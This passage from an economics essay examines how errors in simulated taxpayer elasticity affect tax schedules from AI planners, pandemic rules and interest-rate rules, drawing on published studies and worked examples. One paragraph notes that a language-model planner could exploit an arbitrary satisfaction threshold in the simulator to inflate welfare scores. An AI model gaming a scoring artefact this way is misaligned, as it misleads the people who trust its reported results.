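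The schedules give some reason for doubt. With four workers, the planner put its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just below and just above. In another layout, water divides the map and only one half has both stone and wood. There, the planner set lower rates on incomes between 204 and 510 coins than on low incomes when the two most skilled workers were in the richer half, and higher rates when they were in the poorer half. Zheng and colleagues concede that they can't explain these schedules intuitively, but take the differences as evidence that the method adapts to its surroundings.

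That is a reasonable interpretation if the map is right. If it's wrong, a schedule this closely fitted to the map has also fitted its errors. The formula with a single e has much less room for this, since tuning it can only raise or lower all the rates together. But the restriction also had a price. On equality multiplied by income, the US federal schedule often beat the tuned formula, especially with ten workers, although nobody had optimized it for this economy at all. (The formula is designed to maximize weighted wellbeing, so this measure doesn't suit it.)

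### Simple pandemic rules in altered models

A better way to test robustness is to train a rule in one model and score it in others. Some of the same researchers did this with COVID-19 policy. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) simulated the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., each of which set the strictness of its restrictions on a scale from 1 to 10. A simulated federal government chose a daily payment per person, from $0 to about $55. Stricter rules slowed infections but raised unemployment, and federal payments made the unemployment easier for a state to bear.

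All these governments used log-linear rules. For each of the ten levels of strictness, such a rule multiplies each input, such as the number of infections or vaccinations, by a weight and adds up the results. A level with a higher total is more likely to be chosen. The states share one set of weights, but each state has its own leaning toward strict or loose policy. Anyone can look up how a rise in infections changes the policy, which is much harder with a neural network. The states' rules are simple in this sense, but they still contain roughly 600 adjustable numbers, far more than a flat tax.

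In the simulator, these rules raised federal welfare by 4.7 percent compared with the policies that governments actually followed, and 33 of the 51 state-level governments gained. Without retraining the rules, Trott and colleagues then multiplied the effect of restrictions on infections by between 0.85 and 1.15, and the effect on unemployment by between 0.5 and 1.5. The learned rules still beat the real policies in most of the altered models, losing their advantage only when both changes were large.

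This resembles a test of whether a simple rule still works when the elasticity is wrong, and the rule mostly does. But the errors are small compared with the one in the flat-tax example, where the true e is five times the assumed one. A flat tax would also work with errors this small. Suppose e seems to be 0.5 and ḡ is 0.6, so the designer sets the rate at 44 percent.

| True e | Best rate | Largest possible gain | Gain from a 44% tax |
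|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.150 | 0.134 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| 0.75 | 35% | 0.072 | 0.066 |

When the true e is 50 percent higher or lower than the assumed one, the flat tax still delivers about nine tenths of the available gain. Larger errors cause serious losses, but the pandemic test doesn't include errors that large.

The pandemic rules also had an advantage over a fixed tax rate because they adjust to outcomes. If restrictions work less well than the designer expected, infections rise and the rule tightens the restrictions. Some of the robustness may come from this feedback rather than from the rules' simple form. An experiment could separate the two effects by training a neural network on the same inputs and testing it in the same altered models, but Trott and colleagues tested only the log-linear rules.

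Unlike the tax simulators in this section, this simulator had responses that the researchers fit to real data. They used figures from 2020 and checked the model against the first four months of 2021. The model accounted for 54 percent of the variation in unemployment and 35 percent of the variation in deaths. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a spurious correlation between restrictions and outcomes, since nobody has data on what would have happened under other policies. Such a correlation could produce larger errors than the ones they tested.

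Simple rules didn't keep the federal payments moderate. With the default settings, the learned rule paid out about $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality. When Trott and colleagues made the federal government care four times as much about health relative to the economy, payments rose to $4.4 trillion, about 125 times the default amount. They rose because the federal government could get stricter rules from the states only by paying more. Trott and colleagues had changed the government's values rather than the model's accuracy, but the rule had the same form in both cases, and only the $55 limit restricted how much it could pay.

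The readable weights did help the researchers find a possible flaw. One input was the time since the start of the simulation, and the trained rules relaxed restrictions as time passed, independently of any change in infections. Such a rule would suit a repeat of 2020 better than a new pandemic. Trott and colleagues suggest that a practitioner might want to weaken or remove this input.

### Taxpayers played by language models

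More recent simulators use language models as workers. In LLM Economist, Karten and colleagues give each of 100 workers a short biography and a skill level. Every simulated day, the model playing each worker is given that worker's recent history and chooses how many hours to work. Another language model acting as the planner can change each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points per tax year. Both the workers and the planner improve by using past results included in their prompts, without any change to the underlying models.

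Karten and colleagues ran two versions. In the first, the workers maximize a formula that weighs income against effort, much like the workers in the AI Economist. The prompt includes hints, for example that working less has lowered their score, so they should work more. Here the language model mostly acts as a search method, and the formula strongly influences the elasticity. The researchers estimated elasticities for three tax brackets by regression, starting from the schedule the planner had found. Saez's formula with these estimates then produced higher welfare than the planner's schedule.

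The second version has the seven US tax brackets and workers whose biographies include views on taxes. For example, an entrepreneur's biography describes high taxes as a punishment for success, while a teacher's describes them as a civic duty. The language model judges whether each worker is satisfied with the current taxes, and dissatisfied workers lose a large part of their score. Karten and colleagues couldn't estimate a single elasticity for this population, so they replaced the usual Saez baseline with the best schedule they found by making many small changes to the planner's. They still call it a Saez schedule, although it doesn't contain an elasticity.

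| Schedule for seven brackets | Welfare gain over US federal rates |
|---|---|
| Language-model planner | 93% |
| Planner's schedule after a search of nearby rates | 114% |

Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract that the planner improves on Saez solutions, but it does worse than them in the detailed results of both versions. The satisfaction judgement may explain much of the very large gains over US rates. The penalty was set so that a mismatch of one tax bracket would halve a worker's score. If every worker were dissatisfied under the US rates, satisfying them all would double welfare even if nobody's income or hours changed. The paper doesn't report how much of the 93 percent comes from this.

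A planner can also exploit the penalty. In one example, an entrepreneur who earns about $180,000 is satisfied because the effective tax rate is about 22 percent, below a threshold of 25 percent. Lowering such a worker's rate from 26 to 24 percent could remove the entire penalty. There is no evidence that real entrepreneurs' wellbeing doubles when their tax rate drops below 25 percent, though they may well dislike taxes. A planner with seven brackets can target one group's threshold, while a flat tax changes everyone's rate at once. A flat tax could still exploit an invented threshold if many of the biographies led to the same one.

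*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 households over 120 months. Each month, a language model receives a household's age, job, expected pay, savings and tax rates, and outputs the household's willingness to work as a number between 0 and 1. Another model sets the seven tax rates. Its prompt includes past results for equality and productivity and an instruction to build the society it considers best, but doesn't specify how to weigh equality against productivity. The value judgement that ḡ represents is therefore implicit in the language model, and a reviewer can't look it up.

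According to Wang and colleagues, this planner eventually achieved a better combination of equality and productivity than US federal rates, Saez's formula or no tax. The comparison with Saez is hard to interpret because the general formula they print isn't the usual one. A higher elasticity lowers the tax rate in Saez's formula but raises it at almost every income in the printed version. With an elasticity of zero, the printed version gives a rate equal to the share of people who earn more than the taxpayer, so the poorest pay close to 100 percent and the richest close to nothing. The Saez tax rates in the simulation did fall as income rose, and Wang and colleagues blame this for the formula's poor long-run results. If the code follows the printed formula, the planner outperformed a different rule from the one Saez proposed.

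Taxes also have opposite effects on productivity in the two families of simulators. The economy without taxes always has the highest productivity in the AI Economist but has the lowest in TaxAgent, where its unemployment is above 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent under the three tax systems. The difference is partly one of definition, because Wang and colleagues measure productivity by average wealth. Their economy also lets wages and prices rise when people spend more, so redistribution may raise production by giving money to people who will spend it.

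A designer who measured an elasticity in such an economy could get a negative number, because income could rise as the keep-share falls. The flat-tax formula then no longer gives a usable tax rate. With ḡ at 0.6 and e at −0.1, for example, it gives 133 percent. A search over tax rates would end at the highest rate allowed, whatever that was.

TaxAgent's planner didn't do anything like this. In an example from Wang and colleagues, it moves from the US federal rates of 10 to 37 percent to rates of 10 to 45 percent, a change that a cautious finance minister might propose. Language models are trained on a lot of text about real tax systems, which may keep them close to familiar rates even when more extreme ones would score better in the simulator. This would be a weak safeguard, though, because it depends on the planner not searching very hard. Karten and colleagues searched nearby rates and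 found higher simulated welfare than their planner had, and a more capable planner might find such improvements without help.

### Do the simulated workers respond like people?

None of the teams that built these tax simulators checked its simulated workers' elasticity against one measured in people. Zheng and colleagues report the 0.87 elasticity only to compare it with the value that works best in the formula. Neither Karten and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report an elasticity for their simulated workers, so it is unknown whether the language-model workers respond too much or too little to taxes.

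Some of the developers did compare simulated incomes with real ones. Zheng and colleagues chose skills and effort costs so that simulated incomes would roughly match the US income distribution in 2018. Karten and colleagues drew skills from a curve that fits American census data closely. These choices make a simulated population look realistic, but they do very little to check e. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 under a 35 percent flat tax. The next table shows three simulated workers who match this income exactly.

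| Simulated e | Income with no tax | Income at a 35% tax | Income at an 80% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $41,800 | $40,000 | $35,600 |
| 0.5 | $49,600 | $40,000 | $22,200 |
| 1 | $61,500 | $40,000 | $12,300 |

If e is wrong, the developer can hide the error by adjusting the worker's skill, which nobody can observe directly. The three workers behave differently only at tax rates that the country doesn't have. A close match to census data could even make a simulator more dangerous, because its accuracy at a 35 percent tax may lead people to trust its predictions for an 80 percent tax.

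The flat-tax sweep that Zheng and colleagues used would be a much better check. Anyone with one of these simulators could run the workers at tax rates of 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, measure the slope, and compare it with estimates for people. The measured value of 0.87 is plausible, if only by luck, judging by Lockwood and colleagues' survey of economists. But those economists gave a probability of less than 4 percent to any value above 2, which includes the tuned value of 3.

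Even if simulated workers and real taxpayers had the same e, the two populations could need different policies. The workers in Zheng and colleagues' simulator can't hide income, so their elasticity has to come from changes in the work they do and when they do it. Real people can also avoid or evade tax, and a government can make that harder.

Simulated workers also adjust faster than real taxpayers. Karten and colleagues set the tax year at 128 simulated days because they found that their workers finish adjusting to a new tax within about 120. A designer who expected real taxpayers to adjust as fast would make the mistake described earlier of treating the first year's response as complete.

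The choice of language model could also matter. When Karten and colleagues changed the model in their simulation, welfare rose from 90 percent of the maximum with a small Llama model to 98 percent with GPT-4o. They didn't report whether the workers' elasticity changed. If it did, a government could get a different tax rate by switching models, and neither rate would be based on how its own taxpayers behave.

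### Varying the error and the rule class together

No published experiment appears to test directly whether simple rules limit what a designer can gain from a wrong elasticity, though these experiments come close. A direct test would need to compare at least two classes of rules under at least two sizes of error. Zheng and colleagues compared a rule with one free number to a rule with seven free rates, but scored both in the original simulator. Trott and colleagues put errors into the model, but tested only one class of rules.

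The simpler of Zheng and colleagues' two economies would be a good place to start, because its exponent on effort sets the elasticity, e, exactly. A researcher could train two planners, one choosing a flat tax and the other choosing seven rates, on workers with an exponent of 11 (e = 0.1), and then score their taxes on workers with an exponent of 3 (e = 0.5). In a second run, only the highest-paid fifth of workers would have the wrong exponent during training. The experiment shouldn't need much computing power, because there are only 100 workers and each makes one choice.

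If the pattern in the earlier two-group examples holds, the flat tax should lose about as much as the seven-rate schedule in the first run and less in the second.

Gather-Trade-Build would be a harder test of this prediction because its people trade with each other. Suppose the simulator understates how much builders respond to tax but gets the gatherers' own response right. Gatherers live by selling to builders, so the simulator would also understate how much income gatherers lose when the tax goes up. The error would then affect everyone's predicted income, leaving fewer correct predictions to keep the flat rate from being set too high. A flat tax may therefore protect less against uneven errors in an economy with trade than in the two-group examples, which have none.

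## Cross-model tests: simple interest-rate rules tuned to the wrong economy

Monetary economists have already run something close to the missing experiment. A central bank sets a short-term interest rate to keep inflation and output steady, but nobody knows which model of the economy is right. So researchers tune an interest-rate rule in one model and run it, unchanged, in rival models, which stand in for the real population. The rules have anywhere from two parameters to a dozen or more.

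### A rule with three parameters

Most of these studies use a rule of this form:

rate = ρ × last quarter's rate + (1 − ρ) × neutral rate + α × (inflation − target) + β × output gap

Inflation is the average over the past year. The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. The neutral rate is current inflation plus the real interest rate that would keep a balanced economy steady.

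Suppose the target is 2 percent, inflation is 3 percent, output is 1 percent too high and the neutral rate is 5 percent. The best-known simple rule, which John Taylor proposed in 1993, has ρ = 0 and α = β = 0.5, so it sets the rate at 6 percent. If ρ is 1 instead, the central bank raises the rate by one point every quarter until inflation or output changes.

The parameter ρ measures interest-rate smoothing, or how strongly the rate depends on its own past values. If ρ is above 1, the rate moves away from neutral by itself. With ρ at 1.5, inflation on target and no output gap, a rate one point above neutral will be five points above it a year later.

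### Four models with the same view of expectations

*Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998) uses four models of the American economy, including a version of the Federal Reserve's staff model and Taylor's multi-country model. The models differ in size and in how persistent inflation is, but all four assume rational expectations, meaning that people correctly anticipate how the central bank's rule will work.

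For each of the four models, Levin and colleagues searched for the parameters that kept inflation and output steadiest. The best ρ was always close to 1, ranging from 0.84 to 1.1. They then tested two rules tuned to the staff model, with ρ fixed at 1, in the other three models. Both rules did nearly as well there as the best three-parameter rule with equally volatile interest rates.

More complicated rules did little better than simple ones, even in the models they were tuned to. In one small model, a rule with eight parameters was barely better than one with three. In another, a rule with twelve parameters brought a visible but modest improvement. When Levin and colleagues tested the complicated rules from the second model in the others, the rules' performance was fairly close to that of the best simple rules in two models but much worse in Taylor's. This may be because inflation is very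 persistent in the model the rules were tuned to and much less so in Taylor's.

This is good evidence that restricting a designer to simple rules can limit what they gain from a model's errors, but it's weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, complicated rules "typically perform poorly in the other models", but the detailed results show a clear failure in one model out of three. The simple and complicated rules also came from different models, which could explain part of the difference in their performance.

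Every rule also had to satisfy a cap on interest-rate volatility. One of Levin and colleagues' reasons for the cap was that a model's estimated parameters probably wouldn't hold under policies much more volatile than those in the data. The cap kept the designer near the conditions the models had been fitted to, which may partly explain why the simple rules succeeded.

A rule with few parameters can still depend heavily on the model. Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, studied rules that respond to inflation forecasts, using five models that again all assumed rational expectations. Rules based on forecasts no more than a year ahead could work well in all five models, but rules with longer forecast horizons were less robust.

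One interest-rate rule from earlier research responds to forecast inflation 15 quarters ahead with a coefficient of almost 35. If the forecast is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point, the interest rate moves by about 3.5 percentage points. The rule fits on one line, but anyone who uses it also needs the forecasting model and is exposed to its errors.

### Three models that disagree about expectations

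*Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (Levin and Williams, 2003) uses three models that differ more. Spending and prices depend on what people expect to happen in the forward-looking model, only on the past in the backward-looking model, and on both in the third.

Levin and Williams scored each rule by a loss, the weighted sum of the variances of inflation, the output gap and the quarterly change in the interest rate. In the next table, inflation and the output gap have equal weight, and the change in the interest rate has half that weight.

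| Rule tuned in | ρ | α | β | Loss in forward-looking model | Loss in mixed model | Loss in backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 28.8 | infinite |
| Mixed model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12.0 | 21.4 | 77.3 |
| Backward-looking model | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.4 | 25.8 | 11.5 |
| All three at once | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 12.1 | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| Best possible policy for each model | – | – | – | 9.6 | 19.5 | 11.3 |

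An infinite loss means inflation and output swing ever more widely. For comparison, Levin and Williams calculate that the actual American loss was about 125 percent higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s. They would accept a rule whose loss is 25 or even 50 percent above the lowest possible, but not one whose loss is much more than 100 percent above it.

The strongly smoothed rule in the first row works by changing what people expect. In the forward-looking model, spending today depends on the whole path of future interest rates. A small increase signals that more will follow, so people cut their spending at once and the central bank rarely has to make the later increases. In the backward-looking model, nobody reacts to the signal, and a rate change takes several years to have its full effect. The bank therefore keeps raising the rate, which is far too high by the time inflation falls. It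 then cuts the rate too far in the same way, and each swing is larger than the last.

The best ρ depended mainly on the model and little on the designer's values. Across the twelve combinations of weights that Levin and Williams tried, it was always 1.5 or 1.6 in the forward-looking model and never above 0.5 in the backward-looking model. A ρ of 1.5 therefore comes from an assumption about what people foresee, though a central banker might mistake it for a strong preference for steady interest rates.

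Levin and Williams also found the best policy for each model without limiting it to three parameters, and ran those policies in the other models. The next table uses the same weights as before and shows how far each loss is above the best possible.

| Tuned in | Run in | Unrestricted policy | Three-parameter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking | Mixed | 84% | 48% |
| Forward-looking | Backward-looking | infinite | infinite |
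| Mixed | Forward-looking | 144% | 24% |
| Mixed | Backward-looking | 68% | 581% |
| Backward-looking | Forward-looking | 49% | 50% |
| Backward-looking | Mixed | 32% | 32% |

Levin and Williams conclude that the simple rules show "essentially the same lack of robustness" as the unrestricted policies, but their figures suggest that the comparison depends on the models involved. The forward-looking and mixed models both assume rational expectations. When policies tuned to one of these models were tested in the other, the simple rule had the lower loss in 23 of 24 comparisons across the twelve sets of weights. When policies tuned to either model were tested in the backward-looking model, the simple rule never did better than the unrestricted policy and often did much worse.

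The two studies are consistent because their models disagreed about different things. All the models in the 1998 paper assumed rational expectations, so a complicated rule could go wrong by fitting details that differed between them, while a simple rule couldn't fit those details. But when the models disagree about whether people look ahead at all, the error affects everyone in the economy and ρ acts directly on it, so a simple rule can go wrong too. Similarly, an error in the elasticity e that is the same for everyone can distort the choice of a flat tax as much as that of a detailed schedule.

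Later work has found the same weakness. In *Evaluating Rules in the Fed's Report and Measuring Discretion*, Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland tested the rules that the Federal Reserve publishes in its reports to Congress. One rule, with a ρ of 1, does very well in forward-looking models but leads to infinite volatility in backward-looking ones. *Historical Performance of Rule Like Monetary Policy*, a 2023 review of such rules, still cites Levin and Williams for this problem and notes that too little smoothing is a milder mistake than too much. Too little raises the loss in forward-looking models, but too much can make it infinite in a backward-looking model.

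### Even simpler rules, and rules tuned to several models

Levin and Williams tried to remove the instability by fixing ρ at zero, which leaves only α and β. The rules from the forward-looking model were still unstable in the backward-looking one for six of the twelve sets of weights. In the other six, the loss was at least 191 percent above the best possible.

With one parameter removed, the designer chooses a more extreme value for another. When output counts as much as inflation and interest-rate changes get a weight of only 0.1, the best β in the forward-looking model is 20.6. The central bank would raise the rate by more than 20 percentage points whenever output was 1 percent too high, compared with half a point under Taylor's rule. The rule with β at 20.6 is simpler than any in the tables above, and it is unstable in the backward-looking model.

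Tuning the rule to all three models at once worked much better. Levin and Williams minimized the average loss across the models, which is the same idea as choosing a tax by expected welfare. The resulting rule smooths moderately, with a ρ of 0.6, and its loss is 12 to 26 percent above the best possible in each model. Doubling the number of parameters to six made almost no difference, because details that suit only one model do little to improve a rule that has to work in several. So a designer who already allows for the main disagreement between the models may not also need to restrict the rule's form.

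These compromise rules also did reasonably well in five models that Levin and Williams hadn't used for tuning. With the weights in the tables, the rules' losses were 5 to 52 percent above the best possible. But all five models include some forward-looking behavior, so this was not another test of the most dangerous error.

A rule's robustness depends on which models the designer includes. Levin and Williams discuss earlier work by Marc Giannoni, who looked for rules robust to uncertainty about the forward-looking model's parameters. He measured this uncertainty by the standard errors of the published estimates. His robust rules smoothed interest rates even more than the original optimum, so they did not help in the backward-looking model. The tax designer who considered only a narrow range of elasticities failed in the same way.

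The direction of the adjustment can also depend on the kind of uncertainty. Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, review studies in which the recommended policy was cautious under uncertainty about a model's parameters but very aggressive under extreme uncertainty about economic shocks. They warn that a rule designed to withstand one kind of uncertainty may perform poorly under another.

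### Fault tolerance

The best rules for two models can differ greatly without either doing much harm in the other model. Cochrane and colleagues describe a study by Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Papell and Prodan that tried the same hundred rules in two large models. The best rule had coefficients of 1.0 on inflation and 0.3 on output in one model, and 0.1 on inflation and 1.0 on output in the other. These coefficients don't show how much a central bank would lose by using the wrong rule.

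Levin and Williams measure this using fault tolerance, a concept from engineering. They move one parameter away from its best value, keep the others fixed, and record how quickly the loss rises. The model is fault tolerant if the loss curve is nearly flat around its lowest point, because a wrong parameter then raises the loss only slightly.

A compromise is possible when the flat parts of the models' curves overlap, or when only one model has a steep curve, since the designer can then choose a value close to that model's optimum. If both curves are steep and their low points are far apart, no single value works well in both models. In the worst case, every value makes at least one model unstable.

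When output and inflation both matter, a ρ far below the optimum of 1.5 does little harm in the forward-looking model. The backward-looking model becomes unstable if ρ is much above 0.75. Moderate smoothing is therefore safe in both.

If inflation is the only goal, however, β should be near zero in the forward-looking and mixed models, because the central bank can control inflation through expectations and gains nothing from steadying output. In the backward-looking model, the bank can affect inflation only by changing output, so β has to be fairly large. All three curves are steep. With a weight of 0.5 on interest-rate changes, the best compromise has losses 38 to 127 percent above the lowest possible.

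The same test can be applied to the flat tax. With ḡ at 0.6 and a true e of 0.5, any rate between about 31 and 57 percent delivers at least nine tenths of the possible gain. If e is 0.1, the range is about 62 to 92 percent. In each population, the rate can be off by a fairly large amount, but the ranges don't overlap, so a rate chosen for one population can fail badly in the other. A rate of 59 percent, between the ranges, would deliver at least 85 percent of the possible gain in both populations.

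Levin and Williams acknowledge that fault tolerance, which moves one parameter at a time, can miss harm that appears only when several are wrong together. This is less of a concern for a flat tax, which has only one parameter. But the designer has to calculate the curve in a model, and a model with the wrong e gives the wrong curve. With e set to 0.1, an 80 percent tax would appear to be comfortably inside the safe range.

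### A penalty for leaving the simple rule

A designer could also use a simple rule as a reference point without having to follow it. In a working paper for Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, Ilbas, Røisland and Sveen (2012), in *Robustifying optimal monetary policy using simple rules as cross-checks*, proposed that a central bank should minimize

(1 − w) × ordinary loss + w × (rate − rate under the simple rule)²

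If w is 0, the bank follows its own model completely. If w is 1, it follows the simple rule.

Ilbas and colleagues assumed that the bank trusts a large, mostly forward-looking model of the kind many central banks use. They found the best policy in that model for each value of w, approximated it by a rule with 14 parameters, and ran the rule in two other models. With no penalty, the rule was unstable in the backward-looking model. With Taylor's rule as the reference point, a w of about 0.35 was enough to restore stability, and about 0.55 worked best by both the worst loss and a weighted average. The extra loss in the bank's own model was small up to a w of about 0.6.

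Taylor's rule worked almost as well as the rule that the penalty kept policy near as one that Ilbas and colleagues had tuned to the two rival models, even though nobody had fitted Taylor's rule to any of the three. Following a simple rule exactly was never the best choice. A complicated rule became robust without any limit on its form because the penalty kept it near a rule that didn't come from the bank's own model.

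A tax designer could similarly penalize departures from the current tax rate. Suppose a country has a 35 percent flat tax, and the designer scores each tax rate t by simulated welfare minus (t − 0.35)². With ḡ at 0.6 and a true e of 0.5, the penalty has the following effects.

| Simulator's e | Rate without penalty | Real loss | Rate with penalty | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.103 | 49% | 0.001 |
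| 2.5 | 14% | 0.049 | 25% | 0.021 |

In the first row, the penalty does about as much good as a 50 percent cap. In the second, it raises a rate that is too low, which a cap can't do. It has about the same drawback as the cap, since the 49 percent rate loses 0.055 if e really is 0.1. The benefit also depends on a sensible reference point, and 35 percent happens to be fairly close to the right rate here.

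### How far the comparison with taxes goes

An interest-rate rule responds to the economy every quarter, so its errors can compound until the loss is infinite. A fixed tax rate doesn't respond to the economy, and in the flat-tax example it can destroy at most the entire 0.497 of welfare, so the worst failures in the monetary studies have no exact counterpart. The impatient designer from earlier, who reset the tax every year, is a closer match to an interest-rate rule.

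In another respect, the monetary tests are too reassuring, because the central bank's score usually includes a penalty for volatile interest rates, which discourages extreme parameters. When Levin and Williams lowered the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 0.1, the best β for the three-parameter rule in the forward-looking model rose from 2.5 to 10.4. The earlier tax examples have no such penalty unless somebody adds one.

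The rival models also had to be consistent with American data. In their 2003 study of forecast-based rules, Levin and colleagues checked how long inflation and the output gap persisted in the four models fitted to data, and nearly all the results fell within the range of statistical uncertainty. The AI-built tax simulators had no such check on their elasticities, so their errors could be larger than the differences between these models.

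The monetary studies measure the delivered gain in a second simulator, so they can't detect a mistake that all the models share. For example, Levin and Williams assume that the central bank always knows the true output gap, although they cite research showing that estimates of the economy's sustainable output are often poor. Similarly, testing a tax in five simulators wouldn't reveal an error in e if all five took e from the same flawed studies.

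## Field evidence: measured elasticities and rates that were set on them

The harm from a wrong elasticity depends on how far off a published estimate can be and how long a government takes to discover the error after setting a rate based on it. The real taxes and subsidies in this section provide some evidence on both. People chose all of these rates, so the cases can't show how an AI designer would behave.

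### How far apart the estimates are

Saez and colleagues, surveying mostly American studies, put the best available estimates of e between 0.12 and 0.40. Neisser (2021), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income: A Meta-Regression Analysis*, gathered a larger set of 1,720 estimates from 61 studies and found a wider spread, with about 90 percent of the estimates between −1 and 1. In her data, the elasticity averages 0.287 for income before deductions and 0.403 for income after deductions.

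These averages don't show how much the estimates depend on the researcher's method. Neisser calculated the elasticity a typical study would find with each of several common methods. The results range from 0.053 to 0.120 before deductions and from 0.074 to 0.827 after them. In a summary for the tax-policy site Austaxpolicy, she converts the second range into revenue-maximizing tax rates of 90 percent down to 45 percent.

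The next table shows what happens if a designer sets a flat tax using one of these figures. As in the earlier examples, ḡ is 0.6 and the true e is 0.5.

| Elasticity the designer uses | Flat tax | Real loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.074 (lowest typical result after deductions) | 84% | 0.139 |
| 0.287 (average before deductions) | 58% | 0.013 |
| 0.403 (average after deductions) | 50% | 0.002 |
| 0.827 (highest typical result after deductions) | 33% | 0.008 |

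Either average would have led to a reasonably good tax. But a designer who used 0.1, as in the 80 percent example, could have defended it with published research. An error by a factor of five is therefore realistic, although the designer would have to pick an unrepresentative study, either through bad luck or to support a conclusion they already favored.

### Why careful studies disagree

Deductions explain part of the disagreement. If a tax increase leads somebody to put more money into a pension while earning as much as before, their income after deductions falls but their income before deductions doesn't. With the most common method, Neisser finds an average elasticity of 0.073 before deductions and 0.445 after them. The smaller figure suits a flat tax with no deductions, and the larger one a tax that allows them. A designer who used 0.073 for a tax with deductions would set a rate of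 85 percent instead of 47 percent.

Incomes also change for reasons unrelated to tax. A consultant who earns $200,000 in an unusually good year will probably earn less two years later, whatever happens to the tax rate. And if high incomes are already growing faster than others when a government cuts the top rate, the effect estimated from a simple comparison will include growth that would have happened anyway.

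Researchers try to remove these effects by controlling statistically for past income, and the result depends heavily on which controls they use. A common choice is a person's income in the starting year. Replacing it with controls that separate lasting income from temporary changes lowers the after-deduction elasticity by 0.371 on average, which brings 0.445 down to about 0.07. For a designer with ḡ at 0.6, this change raises the best flat tax from 47 to 84 percent. According to Neisser, it remains unclear which control is right.

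Neisser finds no clear tendency for the elasticity to be higher when researchers measure incomes several years apart, even though a longer gap gives people time to change jobs or retire. This is weak evidence that the long-run elasticity is no higher, because only about 7 percent of the after-deduction estimates use a gap of four years or more. Governments also phase in many reforms over several years, so most estimates mix early and late responses.

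Elasticities can also depend on who reports income to the tax authority. Employers report wages directly, whereas self-employed people report their own income and have more room to adjust it. Neisser finds lower elasticities of income before deductions in countries that rely more on taxes with third-party reporting. She finds no such relationship for income after deductions, possibly because taxpayers usually report their own deductions.

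Researchers' expectations also affect what they publish. A negative elasticity looks like a mistake to them, and a result close to the well-known 0.4 that Jonathan Gruber and Emmanuel Saez published in 2002 looks right. Neisser finds too many statistically significant results and too many estimates in the ranges that economists consider plausible. This selection seems to bias estimates for income before deductions upward. It biases estimates for income after deductions in both directions, but apparently more downward, so their average of 0.403 may be too low.

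### Income that moves instead of disappearing

When personal income falls after a tax increase, some of it may still be taxed in another form. Suppose the owner of a company responds to a 50 percent top rate by taking £20,000 less in salary and leaving the money in the company, which pays 25 percent tax on its profits. The government loses £10,000 in income tax but gains £5,000 in corporate tax. Personal tax records include only the loss. A designer who estimated e from those records would get a value twice as high as it should be and set the top rate too low.

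Kopczuk (2025), in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity*, considers this the biggest weakness of empirical research on e. His main example is the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, which brought the top personal tax rate below the corporate rate. Many businesses then switched to a legal form whose profits are taxed as the owners' personal income. Reported personal income rose, partly because corporate income fell. Kopczuk recommends measuring how revenue from all taxes responds, though few data sets link people to the companies they own.

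Income can also move between years. If a government announces a tax increase in advance, people who control when they are paid take some of their pay early. Income is then unusually high just before the increase and unusually low just after it, so comparing the two years makes people seem far more responsive than they are. When people adjust slowly, as in the earlier example, the first year's data make them seem less responsive than they are. A designer who relies on data from the first year of a new tax could therefore overestimate or underestimate the elasticity.

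### Elasticities at rates nobody has tried

The elasticity depends partly on the tax system where it is measured. Closing a loophole lowers e, as Creedy pointed out, and stricter enforcement can too. Kopczuk cites evidence from property taxes in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and tariffs in India that enforcement changes how strongly people respond to a tax rate.

This can reverse a recommendation. Kopczuk and Joel Slemrod studied a government that chooses both a flat tax rate and how many kinds of income to tax. The best reform may be to redistribute less if the government treats the kinds of income it taxes as fixed, but taxing more kinds lowers e, and the best reform may then be to redistribute more. A designer who is allowed to choose only the rate has to take e as given and can't find the second reform.

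For the same reason, it is risky to justify an extreme tax rate with an elasticity estimated at ordinary rates. People will pay to avoid a tax as long as avoiding it costs less than the tax. Under a 40 percent tax, nobody buys a scheme that costs 60 cents for every dollar it hides, so data from that tax can't show how many people would buy it at a higher rate. Under an 80 percent tax, the scheme saves 20 cents on every dollar hidden. A simulator with a constant e, fitted to behavior at 40 percent, leaves out all such schemes.

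Some responses are also all-or-nothing, such as a business owner's decision to change the company's legal form. Kopczuk notes that the usual formula, which is based on tiny changes in the rate, fails when a small change can set off a large switch. Larger reforms may also provoke a stronger response for their size. Neisser cites Danish research by Henrik Kleven and Esben Schultz that found higher elasticities for them. These effects all suggest that a designer who raises a tax from 35 to 80 percent is more likely to underestimate the response than to overestimate it.

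### The UK's 50 percent rate

The UK taxed its highest incomes at 40 percent from 1988 until 2010. In the 2009 Budget, the government announced a 50 percent rate on income above £150,000 from April 2010. The change affected only about 300,000 people, but according to *50p tax* (2014), an analysis by the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent research institute in London, the 1 percent of taxpayers with such incomes pay between 25 and 30 percent of all income tax.

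The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the UK's official budget forecasts and reviews the government's policy costings, later described how officials had estimated the revenue. They calculated that the new rate would raise an extra £7.5 billion in 2012–13 if nobody changed their behavior. They assumed an e of 0.35, which reduced this by £4.9 billion to £2.6 billion. Mike Brewer, Emmanuel Saez and Andrew Shephard had already calculated a higher e of 0.46 for the highest-earning 1 percent, using changes in top tax rates from the 1960s to the 1980s.

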